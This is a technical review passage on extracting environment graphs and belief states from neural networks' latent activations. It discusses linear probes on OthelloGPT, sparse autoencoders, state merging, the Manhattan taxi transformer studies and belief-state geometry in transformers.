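Much of the evidence on probes comes from OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes recover the contents of the 64 squares from its activations with 99% accuracy. They use 192 directions, one for each combination of a square with one of three contents (empty, the current player's disc or the opponent's disc). In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these separate directions with a factored probe, which has a vector for each square, a vector for each of the three contents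 and a learned map that binds them. The factored probe reached the same accuracy with a little over half as many parameters, whereas a generic compression of the 192 directions to the same size reduced accuracy to 85%.

As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the factored probe works because its designers already knew that boards consist of squares and discs. They also decline to claim that OthelloGPT itself builds the board this way, and one of their controls supports that caution. They made artificial vectors by assigning a random direction to each combination of square and contents and adding up the 64 that applied. The same kind of probe also read these vectors with 99% accuracy. The real network differed only in the geometry of the learned square vectors. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24%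 for the artificial code.

To test whether the board code affects behaviour, the researchers changed one or more squares in the latent state and checked the model's predicted moves. The predictions matched the rules for the altered board almost perfectly. This is much stronger evidence than a probe result, but the test covers only the step from a board to its legal moves, whereas an edge of the environment graph leads from one board to the next.

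Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, argue that decoding boards reveals little about how a model handles such changes. They cite Vafa and colleagues, who found that a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba look for signs of rule violations in the version trained on random legal games. One of their detectors, which needs no labels, measures how far the latent state travels at each move, compared with legal games. It ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This signal about dynamics is real but weak, and it depends on latent distances, which a change of coordinates can alter without affecting any prediction.

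### Sparse autoencoders

The main reply to these problems is to look for features without deciding on them in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to rewrite the latent states of another network as combinations of a few active features. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, describe the standard form, in which a latent state *z* becomes

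*z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ*

Here *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is a direction of length 1, and each *f* is one feature's activation, which is zero or positive. The encoder calculates the activations from *z*, and the decoder adds up the directions. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, so most activations are zero for any given input. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest activations instead of using a penalty. The set of directions, called the dictionary, usually contains several times as many directions as *z* has dimensions.

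In the ring example, the sparser reconstruction is the wrong one. Room 1 with goal 3 was the vector (1, 1) in the shared plane. An autoencoder whose dictionary holds the eight room directions can rebuild that vector correctly from the directions for rooms 1 and 3, with a total activation of 2, or incorrectly from the direction for room 2 alone, with an activation of 1.41.

If position and goal have separate planes, sixteen directions are enough: eight for positions and eight for goals, with one of each active. But if the dictionary has space for 64 directions, it can hold one for every combination of position and goal. Each latent state can then be represented by one feature with an activation of 1.41, instead of two features whose activations add up to 2, so the pressure towards sparsity turns the two small graphs back into one flat graph. The size of the dictionary, which the analyst chooses,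 can therefore determine whether two small graphs or one flat graph appears.

Something similar happens in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that a small autoencoder's features often split into finer ones in a larger autoencoder, but that some of the larger one's features combine several from the smaller. In the same paper, a second autoencoder trained on the directions of the first breaks complex features into simpler parts. Applied to the 64 combinations, this method could recover positions and goals, but the analyst would still have to decide at which level to stop.

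### Features in mazes and board games

The experiment closest to graph extraction is in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024). They trained transformers to find paths through small mazes and applied sparse autoencoders to the activations after the first layer. In one model, each connection between neighbouring cells (an edge of the graph) had its own feature. In another, which encoded the order of its input differently, each connection involved two features, one specific to that connection and one shared by all of them. Switching on a connection's feature could make a model output a route through a wall. Adding connections worked more reliably than removing them.

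This is good evidence that a network can hold a graph in separable pieces and use them. But the task was easier than the ring in one important way, because the prompt listed every connection in the maze. The transformers only had to store the graph, whereas an agent on the ring has to infer it from ambiguous colours. The researchers also still needed labels to find the feature for each connection. Simply comparing mazes with and without the connection didn't reliably isolate its feature, so they trained decision trees on labelled examples.

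Karvonen and colleagues ran a broader test on transformers trained on chess and Othello games, using more than 500 autoencoders for each game. *Coverage* measures how well the best single feature detects each fact about the board, such as a knight on f3. *Reconstruction* measures how well the reliable features together recover the board. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Game and score | Autoencoder on an untrained transformer | Autoencoder on the trained transformer | Linear probe |
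|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders learned to represent most of the board without labels, but they divided it differently from the way a player would. A typical fact about the board had no single feature, and recovering it took several features that each detected a narrower situation. Someone who turned every feature into a node would get a poor graph, even though the features contain nearly all the right information. The researchers also needed labelled games to work out what each feature meant.

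### Whether the features are stable

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features, which suggests that they don't simply reveal the network's own features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted two features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% were shared for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one on Pythia 160M. The percentage was lower for larger autoencoders and rose with longer training. Many of the features that appeared in only one run were still easy to interpret, so interpretability doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another run.

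Later results are less discouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. Most features recurred in either almost all runs or almost none. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same subspaces from run to run, although their individual directions changed.

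This can happen on the ring if an autoencoder has only four features for the plane of eight rooms. One run might learn the directions of rooms 1, 3, 5 and 7, and another those of the four red rooms. Either set represents its own four rooms with one feature each and the other four with two, so the two sets do equally well. An analyst would find the same plane both times but list different rooms as the features.

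The two runs would count as agreeing by the usual criterion, because neighbouring rooms have a similarity of 0.71, just above the threshold of 0.7. Accidental matches above 0.7 are much rarer in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this on a small Pythia model in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. When they randomly rotated one of the dictionaries, no pair of features passed the threshold. Most genuine matches also activated on the same tokens.

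Lim and colleagues found that stability depended heavily on how many features the autoencoder could use at once. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the dictionary was stable across three seeds, compared with 56% at 128 features and 3% at 256. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. They suggest that feature stability varies with the setting, and that an analyst should measure it in the setting being studied.

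Stable features could still be the wrong ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the common features. An autoencoder applied to a real agent might likewise miss rooms the agent seldom visits.

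The same study compared fully trained autoencoders on language models with versions whose directions or activation patterns stayed random or nearly so. The restricted versions scored about as well, with 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the fully trained ones. The board-game results avoid part of this criticism because they measure features against known boards and include an untrained transformer as a control. But that control only shows that the information came from the game-playing network, and doesn't test whether the network uses the autoencoder's directions.

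Shai and colleagues raise a more basic objection to sparse autoencoders, which rest on the assumption that a network would put all its features at right angles if it had enough dimensions, and overlaps them only to save space. In their experiments, the vectors within one process's subspace overlapped because they represented similar predictions. The overlaps in the circle of rooms likewise reflect which rooms are neighbours, so treating them purely as interference would discard information about the layout.

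### From features to edges

Even with a complete and stable set of room features, the edges still have to be found. Reading them from the network's weights, by measuring how strongly each feature drives each of the others after an action, can produce false edges. In the plane of eight rooms, a clockwise move turns room 1's vector into room 2's. The resulting vector has a dot product of 1 with room 2's vector, but also 0.71 with those of rooms 1 and 3. Treating each of these values as an edge would give the clockwise action two false edges from room 1, one back to itself and one to room 3.

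Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this kind of interference a central problem in going from explaining a network's behaviour on one example to describing it in general. An environment graph is a general description, since it has to give the result of every action at every node. On the ring, the analyst can remove the false edges by keeping only the largest dot product after each move, or by running the network on real walks and recording which room's direction gives the largest dot product. The second method again involves recording latent states and counting transitions, but with better coordinates for grouping the states.

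## Many latent points for one true state

Even in good coordinates, the latent states for one room may form several groups. An agent can enter room 3 clockwise from room 2 or counterclockwise from room 4, and a network may produce clearly different vectors in the two cases. An analyst who gives each group its own node gets a *split*, in which one true node appears as several. Whether the network has made a mistake depends on why the vectors differ.

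### Why histories that end in the same room stay apart

The simplest reason one true state can have many latent points is that the network still holds its last input. Suppose the latent state for a ring of 8 rooms encodes both the current room and the last move, clockwise or counterclockwise. The vectors then form 16 clusters, two for each room. A clockwise move from either of room 3's clusters leads to the room 4 cluster for clockwise arrivals. With two possible moves from each cluster, the extracted graph has 32 edges, twice as many as the ring, and all of them are correct. The graph gives the right routes but is harder to edit. When a door closes between rooms 8 and 1, the analyst has to delete four edges instead of two, and missing one can leave a route through the closed door.

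In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) built recurrent networks by hand to imitate an automaton. Such a network forms one dense cluster for each pair of automaton state and input symbol, which identifies the transition the network has just made. One layer of threshold units can detect a particular state followed by a particular symbol, but grouping all the transitions that lead to the same new state takes a further step. With 8 rooms and 2 moves, the count is again 16. For the building with four headings and a door, 64 joint states and five actions would give 320 clusters.

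The number of clusters grows quickly with the length of the memory. A network that codes the room and the last *k* moves can have 8 × 2ᵏ clusters, which is 8,192 for ten moves. If it codes the whole path, the number has no limit.

Next-token training puts little pressure on a transformer to discard information about the past. The model can look back at earlier tokens, so training doesn't force it to compress its history into one vector (Teoh, Tomar et al., *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, 2025).

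Latent states for the same room can also differ because the agent has a different goal. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found that a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan has a plane in its latent space that codes the compass bearing from the taxi's position to its destination. Removing this plane left more than 99% of the model's moves legal, but cut the share of distant destinations it reached from 94% to 23%. Someone who wants a street map should ignore the bearing, though it is needed to predict the taxi's route.

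Finally, the network may have failed to learn that the two histories are equivalent, the only one of these explanations that is an error about the world. It might correctly predict yellow two clockwise moves ahead after entering room 7 from room 6, but predict blue after entering it from room 8. The analyst can't tell which explanation applies from the distance between the vectors, and has to continue both histories with the same moves and compare the predicted colours. Even then, a difference may reflect uncertainty about the room rather than an error about the layout.

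### Merging nodes with the same futures

If the extra clusters are harmless, the analyst can remove them by *minimisation*, which merges all nodes with the same futures. On the 16-node graph, the analyst groups nodes by colour, then repeatedly splits any group in which the same move leads to different groups. This stops at eight groups, because the same move from either of a room's two nodes always leads to the same group. Muškardin and colleagues confirmed that minimisation works on trained networks. When clustering had kept the true states apart, they could extract an automaton with too many states and minimise it to the correct one.

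Exact minimisation needs a yes-or-no answer about whether two nodes predict the same thing, but learned predictions are never exactly equal. Allowing a tolerance doesn't sort the nodes into classes, because sameness within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose that, after the same moves, three nodes give yellow a probability of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, and the analyst treats differences of up to 0.05 as noise. The node at 0.54 matches both of the others, but they differ from each other by 0.08, which exceeds the tolerance.

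The analyst has to add a rule, and each has a cost:

- Merging one pair at a time and averaging makes the result depend on the order. If 0.50 and 0.54 merge first, their average is 0.52 and the third node stays out. If 0.54 and 0.58 merge first, the node at 0.50 stays out.
- Merging everything that a chain of matches connects can join nodes with nothing in common. Steps of 0.04 lead from 0 to 1 in 25 matches.
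- Sorting the probabilities into fixed bins separates 0.549 from 0.551 if a boundary lies at 0.55.

A small difference at each step can also become large over a long walk. If one node's predictions give the true colour a probability of 0.99 at every step and another's give it 0.96, then over 50 steps the first node gives the true sequence a probability of about 0.61 and the second about 0.13.

This problem is minor when the predictions are well separated. On the ring, a well-trained network should give yellow a probability near 1 or near 0 once the room is known, so any sensible tolerance separates the two cases. The problem is serious when the probabilities are spread across the range in between, as they may be in an environment with random outcomes or in a network that has only partly learned the layout.

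### State merging in small recurrent networks

Merrill and Tsilivis start with as many nodes as possible and merge them. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a trained network on a few hundred short strings, recording its latent state and its decision to accept or reject after every prefix.
2. Build a tree with one node for each distinct prefix.
3. Merge two nodes if the network's decisions agree and the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 1 − *κ*.
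4. Minimise the resulting automaton exactly.

The third step has the same tolerance problem. With *κ* = 0.01, two vectors match if the angle between them is below about 8 degrees. If three vectors lie at 0, 6 and 12 degrees, the middle one matches both of the others, but those two don't match each other. A merged node keeps only one of the two original vectors, so the result can depend on the order of merging. Merrill and Tsilivis expect this to be harmless under a strict threshold, because merged vectors are then almost identical. The angles also depend on the network's coordinates, which the data don't determine.

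A language made of repetitions of "ab" illustrates the choice of threshold. At *κ* = 0.5, the method merged too much and returned an automaton that accepted only the empty string. At 0.4, it gave a correct automaton that was almost as small as possible. At 0.01, the automaton was also correct but had many redundant states, and exact minimisation reduced it to the necessary two. It is therefore safer to merge too little at first, because minimisation can remove redundant states later but can't restore distinctions that a loose threshold has erased.

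Merging too little is also a problem, because the original tree only memorises its strings and needs the loops that merging creates to handle new ones. With 300 strings, the method recovered the right automaton for six of seven standard test languages in every run. For the seventh, it did so in three of five runs, and its average accuracy was 99.6%. A version of the usual clustering procedure did about as well on the first six but scored only 57% on the seventh.

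The networks classified held-out strings perfectly after one or two epochs (passes through the training data), but the researchers kept training them for about twenty more. On six of the languages, the number of states in the extracted automaton before minimisation tended to fall as training continued, with some sudden jumps upwards. For one of the harder languages, the researchers needed far fewer strings to extract a correct automaton at epoch 20 than at epoch 2. The network was equally accurate at both epochs, which suggests that the extra states were redundant rather than mistaken.

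Merrill and Tsilivis call this *implicit merging*. They tentatively suggest that longer training pushes each unit's output towards −1 or 1, and a network whose units take only those two values has finitely many latent states. This explanation fits simple recurrent networks but gives little reason to expect the same of a transformer. The exact minimisation was also easier than it would be for a world model, because the networks gave yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities of many observations.

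### The Manhattan study

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested transformers for both splits and merges without examining their latent vectors. Their street graph of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 edges, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training sequence lists the origin, the destination, the direction of every move, and an end-of-ride marker.

The automaton for these sequences has many more states than the map has intersections. The end marker is legal only at the destination, so two taxis at the same intersection with different destinations have different legal continuations. Minimisation can't merge their states, so it can't reduce the automaton to the street map. The automaton has one state for each of the 4,580² = 20,976,400 pairs of intersection and destination, plus one for a finished ride.

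The researchers say that a model *accepts* a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01. They then used two measures:

- *Sequence compression* starts from two different routes of equal length that end at the same intersection with the same destination. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. One rejected token was enough for the pair to fail. The score, compression precision, is the average share of successes.
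- *Sequence distinction* starts from routes to two different states. The researchers found the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are correct.

A compression test on the ring would use colours in place of legal moves and compare two arrivals in room 3. The model fails if it treats them as different states. A distinction test would compare room 3 with room 7, which first differ two moves away. The model fails this test if it treats the two rooms as the same state.

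| Training routes | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model almost never confused different states, but it treated equivalent routes differently in half the cases. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers compared only the next token, so the disagreements appeared further along the routes.

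The scoring is strict. If the predictions after two routes disagreed independently once in every 1,000 moves, all 30 continuations of 80 moves would agree only about 9% of the time. The acceptance threshold also brings back the tolerance problem, because a move with a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other counts as a disagreement.

Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds. At 0.1, the random-walk model's compression score fell to 0.16. At 0.000001, it rose to 0.99, but distinction recall dropped to 0.11 because the model accepted almost anything. They conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold. That conclusion is fair if coherence means a perfect score, but at 0.0001 compression was 0.79 and recall 0.97, which looks much better than the main result.

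Transformers do not always fail this kind of test. OthelloGPT had a compression score of 0.98 when trained on synthetic games, but 0.00 when trained on championship games.

### The reconstructed map and the detours

To show what the failures might look like, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from 6,400 rides that the random-walk model generated between randomly chosen points. They fixed the map's nodes at the true intersections. Their algorithm followed each ride and added real streets while the ride was legal. When a move was impossible, it added a false edge to the endpoint that let the ride continue longest. It allowed one outgoing edge per direction and limited the length of each edge and the number of edges at each intersection.

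The resulting map has streets whose directions don't match their labels and streets that would have to pass over others. Even with these streets, the algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the rides. As a control, the researchers took valid rides and changed the direction of a random move in some of them, matching the model's error rate. The map from these rides was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random mistakes in naming directions.

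Even with the control, however, it is also possible that the model has the right map but loses track of the taxi's position and follows the streets of a different intersection. The algorithm could then explain the rest of the ride only with an edge that jumps from the taxi's true position towards the mistaken one. A mislabelled move in an otherwise valid ride, by contrast, usually needs only a short edge to the true next intersection. The drawing also can't show a model treating one intersection as two, because its nodes are fixed in advance. The inconsistency would instead appear as a false edge or an unexplained ride.

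The study also tested whether the models could still produce valid routes after detours. When random legal turns replaced half of the random-walk model's choices, 97% of its routes were still valid. When they replaced three-quarters, 74% were valid, or 51% if the researchers always forced the turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The shortest-path model did far worse, with fewer than 10% of its routes valid when detours replaced a tenth of its turns.

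All these tests except the probe use only the model's outputs, so they have the advantage of not depending on the latent coordinates. But they can't detect harmless redundancy. A network with 16 clusters for the ring's eight rooms could score perfectly on compression, because its two vectors for each room lead to the same predictions. The score of 0.50 therefore doesn't measure how many latent clusters an intersection has. A failure also doesn't show whether the model has a wrong map or has a correct map but is tracking its position on it incorrectly.

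*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and three colleagues, tests how a model generalises. Its *inductive bias probe* repeatedly fits a trained model to small artificial data sets that respect a proposed set of states, then compares the functions the model learns. On the ring, the labels might depend only on the room, and the probe would test whether the model gives the same label to new histories that end in the same room. Beckmann and colleagues report that this work found a tendency to group states with the same legal next moves. That would merge distinct states, the opposite of the error that the random-walk model seemed to make in 2024.

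### Inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues re-examined the latent vectors of the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the vectors from many visits and subtracted the overall mean. They assigned each new latent vector to the intersection whose average was nearest. For 99.6% of intersections, this assignment was correct on at least 90% of visits.

They also checked that the model uses this code. In 200 cases, they replaced the code for the taxi's position with that of another intersection one move from the destination. The model then chose the correct move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. To test the edges, they trained a probe for each direction to predict the code of the next intersection. The probes were right for 89% of legal moves from intersections that weren't in their training data.

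The latent states for the same intersection still varied widely from visit to visit. After removing the component along the current intersection's direction, the researchers estimated that only about 4% of what remained, measured by squared length, was a fixed property of the intersection. So the model has many latent points for each intersection, but a simple extraction map can recover the right node from nearly all of them.

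Of 146 pairs of equivalent routes examined, 94 failed the compression test. In every pair, including those that failed, both latent states at the end of the routes decoded to the correct intersection. The failures arose later, when the continuations took the taxi into situations that were rare in training, such as being at least 60 moves into a ride and still 20 moves from the destination. In those situations the position signal weakened, and interference from the overlapping codes of other intersections could lead to an illegal move.

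A further experiment kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression was 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. Longer continuations offer more chances to disagree, but length doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. Compression was still 0.93 for destinations 12 to 20 moves away, where the typical continuation had 62 moves, compared with 85 for the most distant destinations.

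The evidence for a good internal map is strong, though the method relied on knowing the true intersections in advance. The evidence that losing track of position explains the compression failures is less complete. Adding the correct position code after every move raised the score from 0.52 to 0.69, which removed only about a third of the failures. The intervention may have been too weak to correct every position error, or something else may also contribute to the failures.

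The right graph also depends on whether the analyst wants to describe the world or the model. A graph of the world puts both routes at one node, but a graph of the model puts them at different nodes whenever the model's later predictions differ, provided the test for same futures is exact.

### Training a model to merge equivalent histories

Teoh and colleagues tried to reduce redundancy during training. Their transformer learns to predict the next token and to make its next latent state predictable from the current one and the new token. They prove that if both predictions are perfect, the latent state contains everything in the history that matters for predicting the future, but it may also contain information that doesn't. For example, the ring network with 16 clusters satisfies both conditions, because the next room and the last move follow from the current room and the new move.

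In practice, the method helped somewhat. The researchers trained on the Manhattan random walks for six epochs instead of one, because performance hadn't converged after the first. The compression score was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for ordinary next-token training, and 95% of routes were valid under heavy random detours, compared with 85%. The latent states also had an effective dimension of 53 instead of 160. But a space with fewer dimensions can still hold many points for the same intersection. Another model, trained to predict several future tokens at once, had an effective dimension of 58 but a compression score of only 0.64.

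*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports a better result for predicting several tokens at once. On the Manhattan data, multi-token prediction made the latent states of equivalent routes more similar and improved compression. The disagreement may come partly from the scoring. That paper counts the fraction of continuations that the model accepts after both routes, whereas a pair of routes fails Vafa and colleagues' test if the model rejects even one continuation.

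## Latent states that hold uncertainty about where the agent is

Minimisation removes extra clusters only if they have the same futures, and even a network that has learned the environment perfectly can have extra clusters with different futures. For example, an agent that starts at an unknown place on the ring and sees red could be in any of four rooms. Its best prediction of the next colour is a mixture that would be wrong for each room alone, so its latent state represents a belief state (a probability distribution over the four rooms) rather than a single node.

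### How a belief changes

Write *b(n)* for the probability that the agent is at node *n*. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief is

*b′(n′) = P(o | n′) · Σₙ P(n′ | n, a) · b(n) / Z*

The calculation has three steps:

1. Move the probabilities along the edges for *a*.
2. Multiply each node's probability by the chance of observing *o* there.
3. Divide by the total, *Z*, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

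The belief update uses only the old belief, the action and the new observation, so a network that stores the belief can discard the rest of its history. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) gives this update for agents that earn rewards. For these agents, too, the belief contains everything in the history that matters for choosing the best action.

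Predictions are also simple to compute from a belief. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) points out that if the agent's policy is fixed, the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the entries in the belief. On the ring, for example, the probability of seeing blue after two clockwise moves is *b*(3). This linearity is one reason to look for beliefs with linear probes.

### Twelve beliefs on the ring

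Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/8 for each room. If it sees red, rooms 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a probability of 1/4 each. A clockwise move shifts these probabilities to rooms 3, 5, 7 and 1. If the agent now sees green, only rooms 3 and 7 remain, with a probability of 1/2 each. Another clockwise move leads to room 4 or room 8, and seeing red doesn't help because both are red. One more clockwise move leads to room 5, which is blue, or room 1, which is yellow, so the agent can then tell which room it is in.

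After the first observation, only 12 beliefs can occur. Eight are certain, one for each room, and the other four spread the probability evenly over a set of rooms.

| Possible rooms | Next colour, moving clockwise | Next colour, moving counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | green 1/2, yellow 1/4, blue 1/4 | green 1/2, yellow 1/4, blue 1/4 |
| 3, 7 | red | red |
| 4, 8 | yellow 1/2, blue 1/2 | green |
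| 2, 6 | green | yellow 1/2, blue 1/2 |

Minimisation can't remove these four beliefs, because each gives different predictions from every other belief. The predictions from {3, 7} match those from room 3 for one move in either direction, but after two clockwise moves the agent sees blue only half the time. Clustering the latent states of an ideal predictor would therefore give a 12-node graph of the model's beliefs instead of the eight-node ring that describes the environment.

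The 12-node graph also needs a different kind of edge from the environment graph, where the action alone determines the next node. From the belief {2, 4, 6, 8}, a clockwise move can lead to {3, 7}, to room 5 or to room 1, depending on the colour the agent sees. Each edge therefore needs an action and an observation as its label, which makes 30 edges in total. A path-finding program that treated every edge as a choice might plan to reach the blue room in one move from {2, 4, 6, 8}, although the agent can't choose which colour it will see.

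These beliefs also restrict how a network can code the rooms. In the plane of eight room vectors, the vectors for opposite rooms add up to zero. If the code for an uncertain belief is the average of the codes for its rooms, the four uncertain beliefs are all at the origin and the network can't tell them apart. Representing eight probabilities that add up to 1 generally takes seven dimensions.

The count of 12 beliefs depends on every starting room being equally likely. If the agent starts in room 3 twice as often as in room 7, seeing green first gives those rooms probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the number of beliefs grows. It stays finite as long as the moves and colours are reliable.

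### Uncertainty that never ends

Now suppose the agent is equally likely to be in room 5, which is blue, or room 1, which is yellow, but its colour sensor makes mistakes. The sensor reports blue 90% of the time in room 5 and 5% of the time in room 1. A report of blue raises the probability of room 5 to 0.45/0.475, or about 95%. Further reports can bring the agent closer to certainty but can't make it completely certain.

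The standard example of lasting uncertainty is Mess3, a process with three hidden states, A, B and C, and no actions. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The process then emits a letter, which matches the new state with probability 0.85 and is each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

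| Letters seen | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AAB | 0.540 | 0.423 | 0.037 |
| AABB | 0.097 | 0.887 | 0.016 |

No matter how many As appear in a row, the probability of state A never exceeds about 0.989, because the process may have just moved and the latest letter may be misleading. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, and none can be merged because each gives different probabilities for the next letter. A perfect predictor therefore needs infinitely many states, even though a graph with three nodes can generate the sequence.

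We can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. With more hidden states, the triangle becomes a *simplex*, a shape with one corner for each state. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted one, shifted towards that letter's corner. Applying the three maps repeatedly in every order produces copies within copies, so the beliefs form a fractal.

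### Belief geometry in transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 to predict the next letter, and recorded its latent states for all possible inputs of up to ten letters. They then used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in the final layer to the three probabilities of the correct belief. The mapped points reproduced the fractal in detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

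A regression from 64 dimensions to a triangle might produce a good picture by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not cause it. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

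A network that represented only its next-letter probabilities would produce the same picture for Mess3, because those probabilities determine the belief through a linear formula. The researchers also tested a process called RRXOR, which avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and 36 beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs matched the true distances between the beliefs (*R²* = 0.95) much better than they matched the differences in next-bit predictions (*R²* = 0.31).

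For RRXOR, though, the regression worked only on all the layers together, because no single layer held the full belief. Clustering the final layer of such a network could merge beliefs whose predictions differ only further in the future, as with rooms 3 and 7.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 with various settings. After attention, but before the layer's small feedforward network, the activations form a different fractal from that of the correct beliefs. Attention adds up contributions from earlier letters, whereas the correct update multiplies probabilities and renormalises them at every step. The paper's formula for this stage starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each letter, smaller for more distant letters. The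 feedforward network then warps the result into the correct geometry.

In one of their settings, where the process is less persistent and the letters are less reliable, the additive formula gives state A a weight of 0.83 after three As in a row, while the correct probability is 0.79. After a long run of As, the weight is 0.93 and the correct probability is 0.82. So an analyst who takes latent states from the wrong point in the network can overestimate how certain the model is.

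Larger language models also seem to track beliefs, at least in sequences built for the purpose. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. Late in these sequences, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best *R²* between 0.83 and 0.99. But high scores are weak evidence on their own here, because for most types of process, latent states from sequences without long-range structure also gave surprisingly high scores.

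Interventions provide stronger evidence. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief code at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards those of the inserted belief. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. But every belief code includes the prediction of the next letter, and the researchers acknowledge that this part could explain the change in output.

### A hidden ring in ordinary text

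The experiment closest to the running example is in Jerpelea (2026), *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. A language model generated ordinary text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions. After each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone.

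A linear probe recovered the correct belief about the active direction with an *R²* of 0.49, and its top prediction was right 58% of the time. An ideal observer who knew the whole procedure would be right 76% of the time. However, the same probe method had an *R²* of 0.41 on a model trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, so a probe can read most of the belief from a model that never learned the ring.

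Jerpelea then averaged the latent states for each of the eight directions, and the averages formed a circle in the right order. This circle could be an artefact rather than a direct view of the graph. Just after a switch, the latent state may still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour of the current one. These traces would shift each average towards its neighbours even if the model did not represent the ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch in each text, the circle disappeared from the two main axes of variation.

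A weaker ring remained in another plane, where it explained 38% of the variance between the averages. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, the true order fitted best, while in the control model it ranked near the middle. This is good evidence that the transformer learned something about the order. But finding the ring required labels for the eight states and the assumption that they formed one.

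### Agents that act

An agent that pursues rewards may hold only part of the belief in its latent state. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate future rewards in mazes and on simulated mountains. As the networks learned, their latent states shared more information with beliefs about variables that mattered for the best action, and less with beliefs about other variables. If an agent on the ring earned rewards only in green rooms, it wouldn't need to distinguish room 3 from room 7. The folded ring with four nodes would be enough, so a graph of the agent's latent states might never show all eight rooms.

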